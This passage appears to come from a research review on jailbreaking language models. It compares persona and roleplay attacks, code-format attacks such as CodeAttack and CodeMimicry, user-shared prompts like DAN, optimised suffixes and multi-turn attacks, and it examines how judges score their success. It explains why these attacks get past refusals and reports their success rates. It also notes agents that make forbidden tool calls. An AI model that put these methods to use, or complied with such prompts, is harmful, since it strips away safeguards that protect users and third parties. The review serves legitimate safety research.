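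Hate speech was the hardest category to elicit, whereas Shah and colleagues had found xenophobia the easiest. The wording of the requests probably accounts for much of the difference. Collu and colleagues asked openly for prohibited content, and they suspect that words naming a minority make such requests easy to recognise. Shah and colleagues asked neutral questions and left the persona to bring up the prejudice. A model playing an innkeeper may insult Brill more readily when asked what he thinks of travellers than when asked to write an insult about Brill, even though the second request is more explicit.

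### How well models play villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Good to be Bad* that language models play villains poorly, which would be surprising if personas released models from their safety training. They tested 18 model versions, including Claude, Gemini and GPT models, on 800 fictional characters, divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains who actively seek to harm others. They gave each model a character profile and a scene, and told it to perform as an expert actor.

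A language model then looked for places where the performance contradicted the profile and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of the severities, D_m is the largest single severity and T is the number of turns the character spoke. Suppose the profile describes a sly innkeeper, and in four turns he loses his temper once, a fault of severity 3. He scores 5 − 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.8.

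Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so the models already had trouble with characters who were selfish but not malicious. The pattern held whether the prompt addressed the model in the first or the third person. Letting models reason before answering did not help; the average for villains went from 2.59 to 2.57.

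Among the villains' traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness had the highest average penalties, at 3.55, 3.54 and 3.52. In one scene, two scheming rulers were supposed to probe each other for weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats, while GLM-4.6, which had the best villain score, wrote a tense exchange of hints.

Yi and colleagues blame the models' poor portrayal of villains on safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness. Their results for character traits only partly support this. Negative traits had a higher average penalty than positive ones (3.41 against 3.16), but loyalty had a penalty of 3.43 even among paragons and 3.74 among villains, higher than deceit. The ranking of models is also ambiguous. Yi and colleagues point out that the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, played villains poorly, but DeepSeek-V3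 and Qwen3-Max scored lower. Most importantly, they did not compare any model with an earlier version of itself.

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the responses people prefer. GPT-4o scored both versions on fidelity to their roles in scenes with several characters. After preference training, fidelity to immoral characters fell from 13.44 to 7.01, while fidelity to moral characters rose slightly, from 15.88 to 16.67. This is much better evidence that later training causes the weakness at playing immoral characters, though it concerns one model, and preference training teaches more than safety.

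The same team also tested two large open models with rewritten character profiles, making moral characters immoral and immoral characters moral while keeping their identities. Making a character immoral lowered the average score in multi-character scenes by about 20 points or more, while making an immoral character moral raised it by less than 4. Reversing a single field of the profile, such as the character's goals, had about half the effect of a full rewrite. Jun and colleagues caution that immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder to write well regardless of training.

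Instructing Qwen3-8B to stay in character raised its average score for immoral characters only from 18.88 to 19.70, and lowered its score for moral ones. This counts against a simple version of the competing objectives explanation, in which an order to stay in character easily overrides what the model learned from safety training.

In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on role-play data, varying villains' share of the dialogue from zero to half. As that share rose, the model got better at representing its characters' knowledge and style, but its scores fell on multiple-choice tests of offensiveness and unfair bias. The researchers also found that a villain was most likely to give unsafe answers when the user's question was close to that villain's background. Collu and colleagues had matched their questions to their personas in this way.

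### Why poor acting does not prevent a jailbreak

A model can play a villain badly and still give prohibited answers in character, so acting quality and jailbreak success have to be rated separately. Suppose a user asks a model to play a sly innkeeper who never says outright what he thinks, then asks him which of two towns is more honest. If the innkeeper bellows that Brill is full of thieves, a rater of acting will deduct points because he isn't sly, while a judge of prohibited content will record a success. If he smiles, pours a drink and tells a story that doesn't answer the question, the rater will score the acting as excellent and the judge will record a failed jailbreak.

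The shouting match in Yi and colleagues' example is the first kind of failure. The model replaced subtle manipulation with open hostility, which is what a judge of prejudice looks for when it is directed at a group. Poor acting could therefore make a biased answer more obvious, and the fidelity scores give no evidence that it makes one less likely.

Jun and colleagues measured both fidelity to character and unsafe output for the same characters. They altered how Qwen3-8B chose words so that the immoral parts of a profile had more influence. Fidelity to immoral characters rose from 6.39 to 14.38, while the share of those characters' lines flagged by a separate safety classifier rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. However, the models were talking to one another in invented scenes, and no user was pressing them for prohibited content, so the low rates don't show that the altered model would resist a jailbreak.

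Yi and colleagues compared villain personas with hero personas, while jailbreak experiments compare a persona with no persona. A model could therefore score lower at acting as a villain than as a hero and still disclose far more as the villain than it would without a persona. Jailbreak researchers also choose personas because they work, whereas Yi and colleagues took theirs from a collection of fiction.

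### Whether the persona has to be immoral

The playful persona that Zhang and colleagues found shows that a character can reduce refusals without being wicked. Wickedness may matter more for the content of the answer. In a further search, the team selected personas by the rate of harmful answers instead of the refusal rate, and found a charming schemer who wanted power. On the TrustLLM prompts, this persona alone raised the rate of harmful answers from GPT-4o-mini from 22.5% to 45.1%, compared with 28.8% for the playful one. But combining the schemer with persuasion did not raise the rate further, which was 44.1% with persuasion alone and 43.7% with both. The contrast between the two personas is only suggestive, because there was just one of each kind and they differed in many ways besides their morals.

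The effect of a persona also depends on which persona is assigned. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) includes a transcript in which Gemma-3-27B refuses to play a sadistic character. An openly evil description can thus trigger the refusal it was meant to avoid. Collu and colleagues likewise failed with personas of notorious real people such as Hitler. A persona can also make a model more cautious. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%.

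Another possibility is that almost any role reduces refusal to some extent. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that, in a task about dividing resources between groups, models refused far less often with either of two personas than with none. Both personas had personality traits, so the paper suggests a bare name as a better test of whether the role alone is responsible. Collu and colleagues came close to that test when they tried common names, which had a clear effect on Gemini but little on GPT-3.5-turbo.

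Jun and colleagues' method of rewriting profiles could separate the effect of a role from the effect of the character's morals. An experimenter could write two versions of the innkeeper with the same history and manner of speech, one fair-minded and one spiteful, and count how often the model refuses and how often it ranks the towns with each. If both versions reduced refusals equally, the role or its instructions would be responsible for the reduction. If only the spiteful innkeeper ranked the towns, his morals would have shaped the answer.

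## Experiments with code-format prompts

According to the mismatched generalisation hypothesis, refusal learned from conversation doesn't carry over to other formats. If so, a model should refuse a request less often when it is written as code and nothing else changes, and refusals should become rarer as the prompt looks less like ordinary writing.

Researchers have tested this with attacks that put a request into an unfinished program and ask the model to complete the program. Most of the requests concern crime, weapons or malicious software, so social bias in generated code needs separate tests.

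### Distance from ordinary writing

CodeAttack (Ren et al., 2024) was an early systematic test of code-format prompts. Ren and colleagues sent each of the 520 AdvBench requests once to each of eight models and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with the majority vote of human judges 95% of the time.

The team wrote three versions of the prompt, which differed in how the program stored the request. One kept it as a readable sentence, and the other two made it look progressively less like ordinary text. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

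| Model | Readable sentence | Less like text | Least like text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94 | 92 | 84 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22 | 28 | 80 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12 | 32 | 81 |
| Claude 1 | 89 | 87 | 84 |
| Claude 2 | 24 | 36 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33 | 88 | 54 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40 | 90 | 70 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 93 | 93 | 82 |
| Average | 51 | 68 | 78 |

The averages rise in line with the second prediction, but results varied widely between models. Most of the last rise comes from Claude 2 and the two versions of GPT-4. GPT-3.5, Claude 1 and CodeLlama complied about 90% of the time when the request was readable, and slightly less when it wasn't. Llama 2 7B's compliance fell from 88% to 54% between the last two versions of the attack, which Ren and colleagues attribute to smaller models often misreading the task. Their headline claim, that CodeAttack gets past every model's safeguards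 more than 80% of the time, depends on choosing the most successful version for each model.

The model has to complete a program in all three versions, so pressure to finish the code can't easily explain the differences between them. Disguise can, because a request that is harder to read is also harder to recognise as harmful, in prose as well as in code. When the sentence stayed readable inside the program, the later GPT-4 answered only 12% of the requests, so the code format had little effect on that model without the disguise.

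Ren and colleagues also found that using Go instead of the more common Python raised the success rate on Claude 2 from 24% to 74%, which they attribute to the smaller amount of Go in training data. In another test, they put harmless code before the request, and models became more likely to complete the harmful part. They suggest that training on code teaches models to put finishing a program ahead of avoiding risk, an explanation closer to competing objectives than to mismatched generalisation.

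### CodeMimicry and its rivals

CodeMimicry, which Liang and colleagues published in September 2026, automates the attack by having a second language model write the program and revise it after a failure, for up to five attempts per request. The team tested it on eight commercial and open models with 50 AdvBench requests. GPT-5 chat scored each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

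The next table compares CodeMimicry with four of the ten other methods they ran. Like CodeMimicry, PAIR uses a language model to rewrite a failed prompt, but it writes in ordinary language. The other three use fixed templates.

| Method | Form of the prompt | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-5 chat (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Average of eight models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMimicry | Code | 90 | 96 | 90 | 96.25 |
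| CodeChameleon | Code | 94 | 94 | 70 | 85.00 |
| EquaCode | Code and equations | 82 | 84 | 24 | 78.25 |
| PAIR | Prose | 32 | 18 | 0 | 34.25 |
| CodeAttack | Code | 36 | 6 | 4 | 28.25 |

The comparison with PAIR is the most informative, because both methods used the same model to write prompts and had the same limit of five attempts. CodeMimicry needed 1.51 attempts on average and PAIR needed 4.18. The comparison with CodeChameleon and EquaCode is less even, because CodeMimicry revises its prompt after a failure and those two methods use fixed templates. CodeMimicry succeeded on the first attempt 75.5% of the time, which is below the final success rates of both template methods, so much of its lead over them comes from revision.

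CodeAttack did slightly worse than PAIR on average, so writing an attack as code does not by itself make it better than a prose attack. The two sets of CodeAttack results do not show that models have improved since 2024, because the teams used different models, judges and samples of requests.

On 70 requests from HarmBench, another public collection, CodeMimicry averaged 96.07%, but its rate on Claude Sonnet 4 was 74.29%. The newest models in either test, GPT-5 chat and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025. Results might be very different for models of late 2026 if their developers have since trained them on code attacks.

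The judge's reliability is also somewhat uncertain. GPT-5 chat agreed with four human experts on about 90% of 300 answers, but those answers came from an existing dataset, not from CodeMimicry. It was also one of the eight target models, so some of the answers it graded were its own.

Changing the programming language made almost no difference to the success rate this time. Against Llama 3.3 70B, CodeMimicry succeeded on 98% of requests in Python, Julia and Java and 96% in Go. With Python already at 98%, the rate could not have risen as much as it did on Claude 2. However, the attack needed more attempts in the other three languages than in Python, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues' account would predict.

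### What the surrounding instructions add

A CodeMimicry prompt consists of an unfinished program and a fixed set of instructions around it. Liang and colleagues varied the instructions with GPT-4o as the target. Removing the wording against refusal produced the drop from 90% to 32%, and the other conditions make that drop easier to interpret.

With only 50 requests, each rate is quite uncertain. A standard way to express this is the Wilson 95% interval, which for an observed rate p in n trials runs between

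(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 45 successes in 50, the interval is (0.900 + 0.038 ± 0.092) / 1.077, or about 79% to 96%. The table lists intervals calculated the same way for every condition.

| Instructions around the program | Successes out of 50 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 45 | 90% | 79–96% |
| Same instructions, reworded | 36 | 72% | 58–83% |
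| Brief request to complete the code | 20 | 40% | 28–54% |
| None, program only | 18 | 36% | 24–50% |
| Full instructions without the wording against refusal | 16 | 32% | 21–46% |

The gap between the full instructions and the program alone is far too large to be due to chance. If the two conditions are treated as separate samples, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 36 to 67 percentage points. The loss from rewording is less certain because the intervals overlap slightly. The last three conditions are too close to rank.

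Once the wording against refusal was removed, the remaining instructions gave no detectable advantage over sending the program with no instructions. Most of the instructions' effect therefore seems to come from telling the model not to refuse, which is a textbook case of competing objectives and has nothing to do with code. Liang and colleagues present their attack as evidence that safety training has not caught up with models' coding ability, but on GPT-4o the code format explains only part of the attack's success.

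The code format probably explains some of the attack's success. In Zhang and colleagues' persona experiments, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to only 3.7% of AdvBench requests in their original wording, compared with 36% for the program alone. The two teams used different judges, and CodeMimicry can retry, so the format's true effect may be smaller than this comparison suggests.

Even the program alone contains ordinary language, in the comments that programmers write for human readers. When Liang and colleagues removed the comments but kept the full instructions, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 90% to 20%. They infer that structured code can still bring out unsafe completions without comments. However, the comments also specify what the model should write, so some attempts may have failed because the prompt no longer made the request clear.

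### The same request in prose and in code

Experiments not designed as attacks come closer to changing only the format. *How (un)ethical are instruction-centric responses of LLMs?* (2024) introduced about 7,745 harmful questions that a model could answer in either text or pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. Asking for pseudocode raised the rate of unethical answers by about 2 to 38% across two Llama 2 models and two Mistral models. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), a thesis, reports higher harmfulness scores for pseudocode answers on every topic. Its models and topics overlap so much with those of the 2024 paper that it is hardly an independent replication.

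Asking for pseudocode also changes the task. Pseudocode consists of steps, while a text answer can discuss a subject without giving any. For example, a model can write an essay on the honesty of people from Arden and Brill without ranking the towns, but a function that rates their honesty has to return a score. A model could therefore apply the same standards to both formats and still produce pseudocode that is more harmful than its text answers.

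*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reports a large gap in refusal rates, based on Young and Moody's own unpublished benchmark. Thirteen models specialised for programming nearly always refused to explain harmful topics, but their refusal rates for matching requests for working code were between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points lower. This is striking because a working malicious program is usually more dangerous than an explanation of one. But the comparison has a similar problem, because an explanation and a program are different products. It shows how models treat two kinds of task rather than one task in two formats.

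Young and Moody also reviewed thirteen public sets of prompts for testing refusal of malicious code, and none reported a standard measure of how well several judges agreed on its refusal labels. Some refusals may also come from a provider's filter rather than the model. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), the outside provider used to access an open model rejected 115 of AdvBench's 520 requests, apparently with a filter that acted before they reached the model.

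The best-controlled evidence concerns agents, models that can use external tools such as a calendar or a database. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) first gave Llama 3.1 8B the same harmful requests in two setups. It refused 58% as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. The agent's prompt included a role, instructions for using tools, and descriptions of the tools in JSON, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

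A second experiment isolated the effect of the format. Each model had to judge whether a request was safe before using any tool. It saw the tool descriptions in JSON in one condition and the same information in plain text in the other. The table shows the percentage of 176 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Descriptions in JSON | Descriptions in plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 72.2 |
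| Qwen3 8B | 36.9 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 70.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4 | 57.4 |
| Average | 45.0 | 70.6 |

The small open models account for nearly all of the average difference. For the two commercial models, the differences are about nine points in opposite directions, which is close to what chance could produce with 176 requests. GPT-5.4-mini refused more often with JSON, but this doesn't indicate better judgment, because it handled fewer requests correctly once harmless ones were included (61.6% against 72.2%). Format can therefore have a very large effect on whether a model refuses the same request, but these results don't establish that it does in stronger models.

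Pan and colleagues changed the format of the model's input, but a code-format prompt also dictates the format of its output. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested output format in agents that take customers' orders. Requiring answers to fit a JSON template did not make any of four models accept more unsafe orders, and the rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 13.3% to 8.3%. The unsafe orders were faulty orders rather than requests for prohibited content, so the result is weak evidence about jailbreaks. It counts against the idea that any structured output makes a model less likely to reject unsafe input.

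Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, compared what newer models wrote with what they did as agents. All six models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, sometimes refused in text after making a forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even when the prompt told the models to check that each action was permitted. The researchers scored only the final message, after all tool calls had ended, so some of these models may have looked up private records and then declined to reveal them. A model that did this still failed to refuse the action, but it didn't necessarily accept in code what it rejected in words.

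### Whether the harm is easy to recognise

Some experiments have found the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. In *RedCode*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked agents built on 19 models to carry out risky operations, such as deleting a sensitive system file. The agents rejected operations more often when they were given as code than when they were described in ordinary language. They also rejected Python more often than Bash, a language for giving commands to an operating system.

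These prompts used code to state the operation exactly, while CodeAttack's most successful prompts on GPT-4 used it to make the request harder to read. That difference could reconcile the results if refusal depends more on whether the model can recognise the harm in a prompt than on whether the prompt is code. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly found that seven models were far more likely to write malicious code when the instruction itself looked harmless than when it stated the purpose openly.

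Safety training can extend to code. *Willing but Unable* (2026) reports that a model with 14 billion parameters refused all 70 prompts asking for code with a particular security flaw, in each of three runs. A 7-billion-parameter model refused about 73% of the prompts set in longer programs but only 5% of those set in short extracts, although the instructions were identical. The paper suggests that the longer programs look more like the harmful examples in safety training. If so, refusal depends on how closely a prompt resembles those particular examples, and two pieces of code can differ in this as much as code and prose do.

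A prompt's vocabulary also affects whether models refuse it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a cyber defense competition, where every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them. An attack that replaces alarming words with bland function names may therefore benefit from the new wording as well as the new format.

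Changes of style within ordinary language can also affect refusal. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), rewriting unsafe requests in technical terms increased compliance by 8 to 19% in all eight models tested, while phrasing them as questions slightly reduced it in six. Code-format prompts usually use technical language and state a task instead of asking a question. A test that gives the same instructions in prose and in code would therefore need equally technical wording in both to isolate the effect of the format.

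## How these attacks compare with other jailbreaks

### Prompts that users shared online

Researchers designed the prompts in most of these experiments, but ChatGPT users had been writing and trading their own since late 2022. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) examined 78 jailbreak prompts collected from one website between February and April 2023. They classed 76 of them (97%) as pretending, meaning the prompt set the request in an invented situation, and about three quarters of the 78 used no other technique. Fourteen claimed special authority over the model, for instance by announcing a developer mode, and five gave it a different task, such as translation.

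The attempt counts reported by Liu and colleagues imply that 70 prompts assigned a character and only two asked the model to run a program. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the character prompts succeeded in 87% of attempts and the program prompts in 69%. The model answered every question about political campaigning and government decisions, which inflates both rates. Without those two subjects, the rates are 83% and 59%. The program prompts sometimes failed because ChatGPT explained the program and ignored the question inside it. Two prompts are too few to compare roleplay with code in general, but their small number suggests that users rarely shared code prompts at the time.

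GPT-4 gave prohibited answers in 74.6% of attempts with the 78 prompts and 29.0% without them. (The paper's text gives 87.2% for GPT-4, but its tables show that figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo.) Excluding the same two subjects widens the gap, to 66% with the prompts and 5% without. GPT-4 resisted most in the category of harmful content, which includes hatred and harassment, but the prompts still worked 45% of the time there, compared with once in 25 attempts for direct questions.

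A larger collection covers all of ChatGPT's first year. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, all posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these (9.3%) as jailbreaks, mostly from tags users had attached. Three people then independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

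Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups of similar wording, only 11 of which contained nine or more prompts. The DAN prompt and its close variants formed the earliest and most widespread group. The researchers first found it on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums about a month later. Other groups relied on a story, a fictional world, or a second character who contradicts the model's normal reply. The ordinary prompts closest in meaning to the jailbreaks asked ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story, so blocking the jailbreaks by topic would be hard to do without also blocking harmless games.

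The team tested five prompts from each of the 11 large groups on 390 questions, five times each. GPT-3.5 gave prohibited answers to 41.0% of the questions without a jailbreak prompt and 68.5% with one. For questions about hate speech, the rate rose from 13.3% to 58.7%. The prompts occasionally made prohibited answers less likely. The rate for political lobbying fell from 96.7% to 89.6%, and in one case the model declined to write campaign emails because its persona existed for a different purpose.

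In the same experiment, an automatic scorer rated more than 22% of answers as toxic for a group of prompts that required swearing in every sentence, compared with 0.01% for the DAN group. Releasing the model from its rules did not by itself make it abusive, and most of the hostility seems to have come from prompts that asked for it. However, the scorer measured tone, so it could miss prejudice in politely worded answers.

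The average success rate of these prompts on GPT-3.5 fell from 68.5% for the March 2023 version and 67.1% for the June version to 10.3% for the November version. The November version also refused harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1, when they came with one of the failed prompts. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the prompts. If so, it depended largely on their exact wording, since random misspellings in a tenth of the words raised the highest success rate from 48% to 86%. Claude v1.3's refusal of a harmless request in Wei and colleagues' roleplay tests looks like the result of a similar defence, one that reacts to the roleplay and not to the request.

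Collections of this kind overrepresent successful prompts, since few people post a prompt that failed. They also count each distinct prompt once, however often people used it, so finding pretending in 97% of prompts doesn't mean that 97% of attempted jailbreaks involved it. Private prompts are missing as well. Some Discord users asked others to keep prompts off public sites to avoid detection, and one group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Finished prompts also show little of the drafts that led to them. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) instead studied how 92 people with varied expertise created jailbreaks.

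### Other kinds of jailbreak

"Roleplay" and "code" describe what a prompt contains, while the names of some other jailbreaks describe how an attacker finds the prompt, so one attack can belong to two families. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains that in PAIR, the prose method that did much worse than CodeMimicry, the model that rewrites the requests may use fiction or roleplay. CodeMimicry also belongs to two families, since it is both a code attack and a rewriting attack.

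Optimised suffixes are near-gibberish strings found by computer search. One search method, GCG, looks for a string that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. It uses the model's parameters, so the attacker needs an open model to search on and can then try the result on a closed one. Many-example prompts put dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges before the real request. Gradual attacks begin with harmless requests and become more demanding over several turns. Ciphers and rare languages exploit the same gap in safety training as Base64.

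The table compares the practical demands of each kind.

| Kind of jailbreak | Access needed | Cost to the attacker | Readable by a person? | Use on other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay prompt | Ordinary chat | Low if ready-made | Yes | Good for the best prompts, uneven for the rest |
| Code-format prompt | Ordinary chat | Low for a template, higher with revision | Mostly | Varies with the model and template |
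| Optimised suffix | The parameters of some open model | Heavy computation | Usually not | Works on some models and fails on others |
| Rewriting by a model | Ordinary chat and a second model | Several attempts per request | Yes | The attacker writes a new prompt for each target |
| Many examples | Ordinary chat with room for a long prompt | Long prompts | Yes | Needs a target that accepts long prompts |
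| Gradual pressure | A conversation of several turns | Several replies per request | Yes | Varies with the model |
| Cipher or rare language | Ordinary chat | Low | Only after decoding or translation | Needs a target that can read the form |

Roleplay jailbreaks are popular, probably because they take little skill. An attacker can paste a persona prompt into a chatbot, and people can read, adapt and share the prompt. These attacks are also cheap. Liu and colleagues spent about $402 on 31,200 queries, or a little over a cent each.

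The best shared prompts also worked on models they weren't written for. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the most effective prompt for each subject succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 95% on Vicuna. The average prompt transferred less well, raising the success rate on PaLM 2 only from 52.8% to 55.5%.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared 37 methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, using the same 313 forbidden requests. The most effective methods used one language model to attack another, either by rewriting the request, as PAIR does, or by persuasion. Two versions of GCG worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the other two models, and Souly and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained newer models against the kind of strings GCG produces. Most methods drew poor answers, but an attacker who tried all 37 and kept the best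 answer to each request would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1 on every model.

### Scoring the quality of an answer

Those scores come from StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built after they failed to reproduce some published results. Another team had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried it, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent, though keyword judges count such answers as successes.

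StrongREJECT uses a language model to decide whether the answer is a refusal and to rate how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. It then rescales the two ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Suppose the innkeeper says that people from Brill are less honest than people from Arden, and gives a plausible reason with little detail. The judge finds no refusal and rates the answer 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness. On a scale from 0 to 1, these ratings become 0.25 and 0.75, so the score is (1 − 0) × (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5. A keyword judge would have counted the answer as a full success. If the innkeeper rambled without naming a town, he could get the lowest rating on both scales and score 0, the same as for a refusal.

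Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers from four models and used the median rating for each answer as the standard. On a scale from 0 to 1, a keyword judge overestimated the harm by 0.48 on average and an older GPT-4 judge by 0.21, while StrongREJECT was off by 0.01. The keyword judge also ranked the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo partly backwards. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT and 0.82 for a classifier from the HarmBench team.

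The formula works better for requests for instructions than for prejudice. Souly and colleagues wanted to measure how much an answer would help someone with a harmful aim, and they criticise older judges for giving credit to text that is merely toxic. So their hate category includes requests for something usable, such as an advertisement that discourages gay customers. If the innkeeper just shouts that everyone from Brill is scum, his answer is openly prejudiced but might get a low score because it has little specific content. A study of prejudice needs a judge that scores whether the answer demeans or ranks a group.

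### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may answer poorly because it is still partly refusing, or because the jailbreak has made it less able to do the task. To tell which, Souly and colleagues applied the 37 methods to Dolphin, a model retrained to remove its safety training. Dolphin answers forbidden requests anyway, so a jailbreak can only change how well it answers. They also used the methods to ask GPT-4o 171 ordinary exam questions, which it has no reason to refuse. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers.

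Nikolić and colleagues call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. To measure it exactly, they needed questions that a model refuses but that have known answers, so they trained or instructed Llama models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology. They then used jailbreaks to get the answers back. The tax is

(BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil,

where BaseUtil is the share of questions that the original model answers correctly and JailUtil is the share of correct answers among those it gives under attack. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR imposed a tax of 91%, which means that only about 8% of the answers it obtained were right.

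Other jailbreaks reduced accuracy much less. Prompts with many examples left accuracy almost unchanged, but when the same model was instructed to refuse biology questions, they got it to answer fewer than 20% of them. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced the quality of answers, and larger models lost accuracy too. A simple instruction cancelling the order to refuse got the model to answer again with no loss of accuracy, so the refusal instruction itself had not made the model less accurate.

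Because these refusals were artificial, the team also ran a test that relied on a commercial model's own safety training. They rewrote school math problems to be about bombs or drugs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. PAIR and a related method got answers to more than 99% of the problems. Across the jailbreaks tested, accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with equivalent problems about unicorns and other unusual but harmless subjects.

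PAIR was among the best methods in Souly and colleagues' comparison but reduced accuracy the most in this one, probably because the tasks differ. A model that rewrites a math problem may drop or change a number the answer depends on, whereas an open-ended request can keep its meaning through a good deal of rewording. None of the eight attacks was a plain roleplay or code-format prompt, so those prompts may affect accuracy quite differently.

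The jailbreak tax offers little protection against prejudice, because an insult doesn't have to be accurate. But it makes a biased answer harder to interpret. If a jailbreak can make a model fail at sums it could otherwise do, it may also distort what the model writes about a group. So a ranking of Arden and Brill that appears only under a heavily disruptive prompt is weaker evidence of a learned association than the same ranking under a mild one. A researcher could check for this distortion by adding a few factual questions about the towns to the same prompt and seeing whether the model still answers them correctly.

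### How judging errors change the results

Better scoring rules still depend on a judge that applies them correctly, and judges differ widely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automatic judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general language models wrongly flagged fewer answers in most cases, but they found between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones.

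These differences are large enough to change an experiment's conclusion. Suppose that 50 out of 100 answers are harmful and that the judges perform as they did in Gao's test. The classifier would flag about 58 answers as harmful, while the language model that missed the most harmful answers would flag three or four. A team using the classifier would report that the jailbreak usually works, and a team using that language model would report that it hardly ever does.

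One remedy is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. With the classifier's precision of 0.835, a reported rate of 90% becomes about 75%. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), this correction moved the best-of-N attack from first place to last. Best-of-N produces many variations of a prompt and succeeds if the judge flags any one answer. The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back harmful answers the judge missed, so it can make a rate too low.

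Nguyen and colleagues point out that a judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts just as real successes do, so they most affect the results of attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 harmless answers is about 64%. Errors on similar answers are probably not fully independent, so the true figure could be lower. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

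*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that using a safety classifier as a judge inflated the apparent success of code attacks and encoded requests by 41 to 68%. The classifier checks whether text looks harmful, and a program can look harmful without doing what the user asked. The size of the inflation is uncertain because the comparison judge was a language model, checked against one person's labels with moderate to good agreement. Ren and colleagues and Liang and colleagues used general language models as judges, so their results may not have this error.

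Shared tests remove some of these differences. *JailbreakBench* (2024) archives the prompts that attackers submit and measures all attacks and defences in the same way. Using the same judge makes results comparable, but not necessarily correct. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges with human labels and points out that the judges define success differently. Judges can also be attacked. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews research on texts that manipulate the model judging them. Gao got the trained classifier to reverse 21 of 30 correct verdicts by adding an optimised string.

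### Resistance in newer models

Developers have become better at stopping particular attacks. *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang et al., 2026) tested several older methods on seven models, using the 100 requests from JailbreakBench. PAIR and an optimised-suffix method each succeeded less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.2 and on two Claude 4.5 models. Attacks spread over several turns did better, and one worked on 59% of requests to GPT-5.2 and about 20% of those to the Claude models.

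A new multi-turn attack by Hung and colleagues succeeded on at least 93% of requests to every model. Some of these successes may be false positives, because a single language model judged the answers and the attack could produce dozens of candidates for each request. Even so, the gap between old and new attacks suggests that a model's resistance to known methods is a poor guide to its resistance to new ones.

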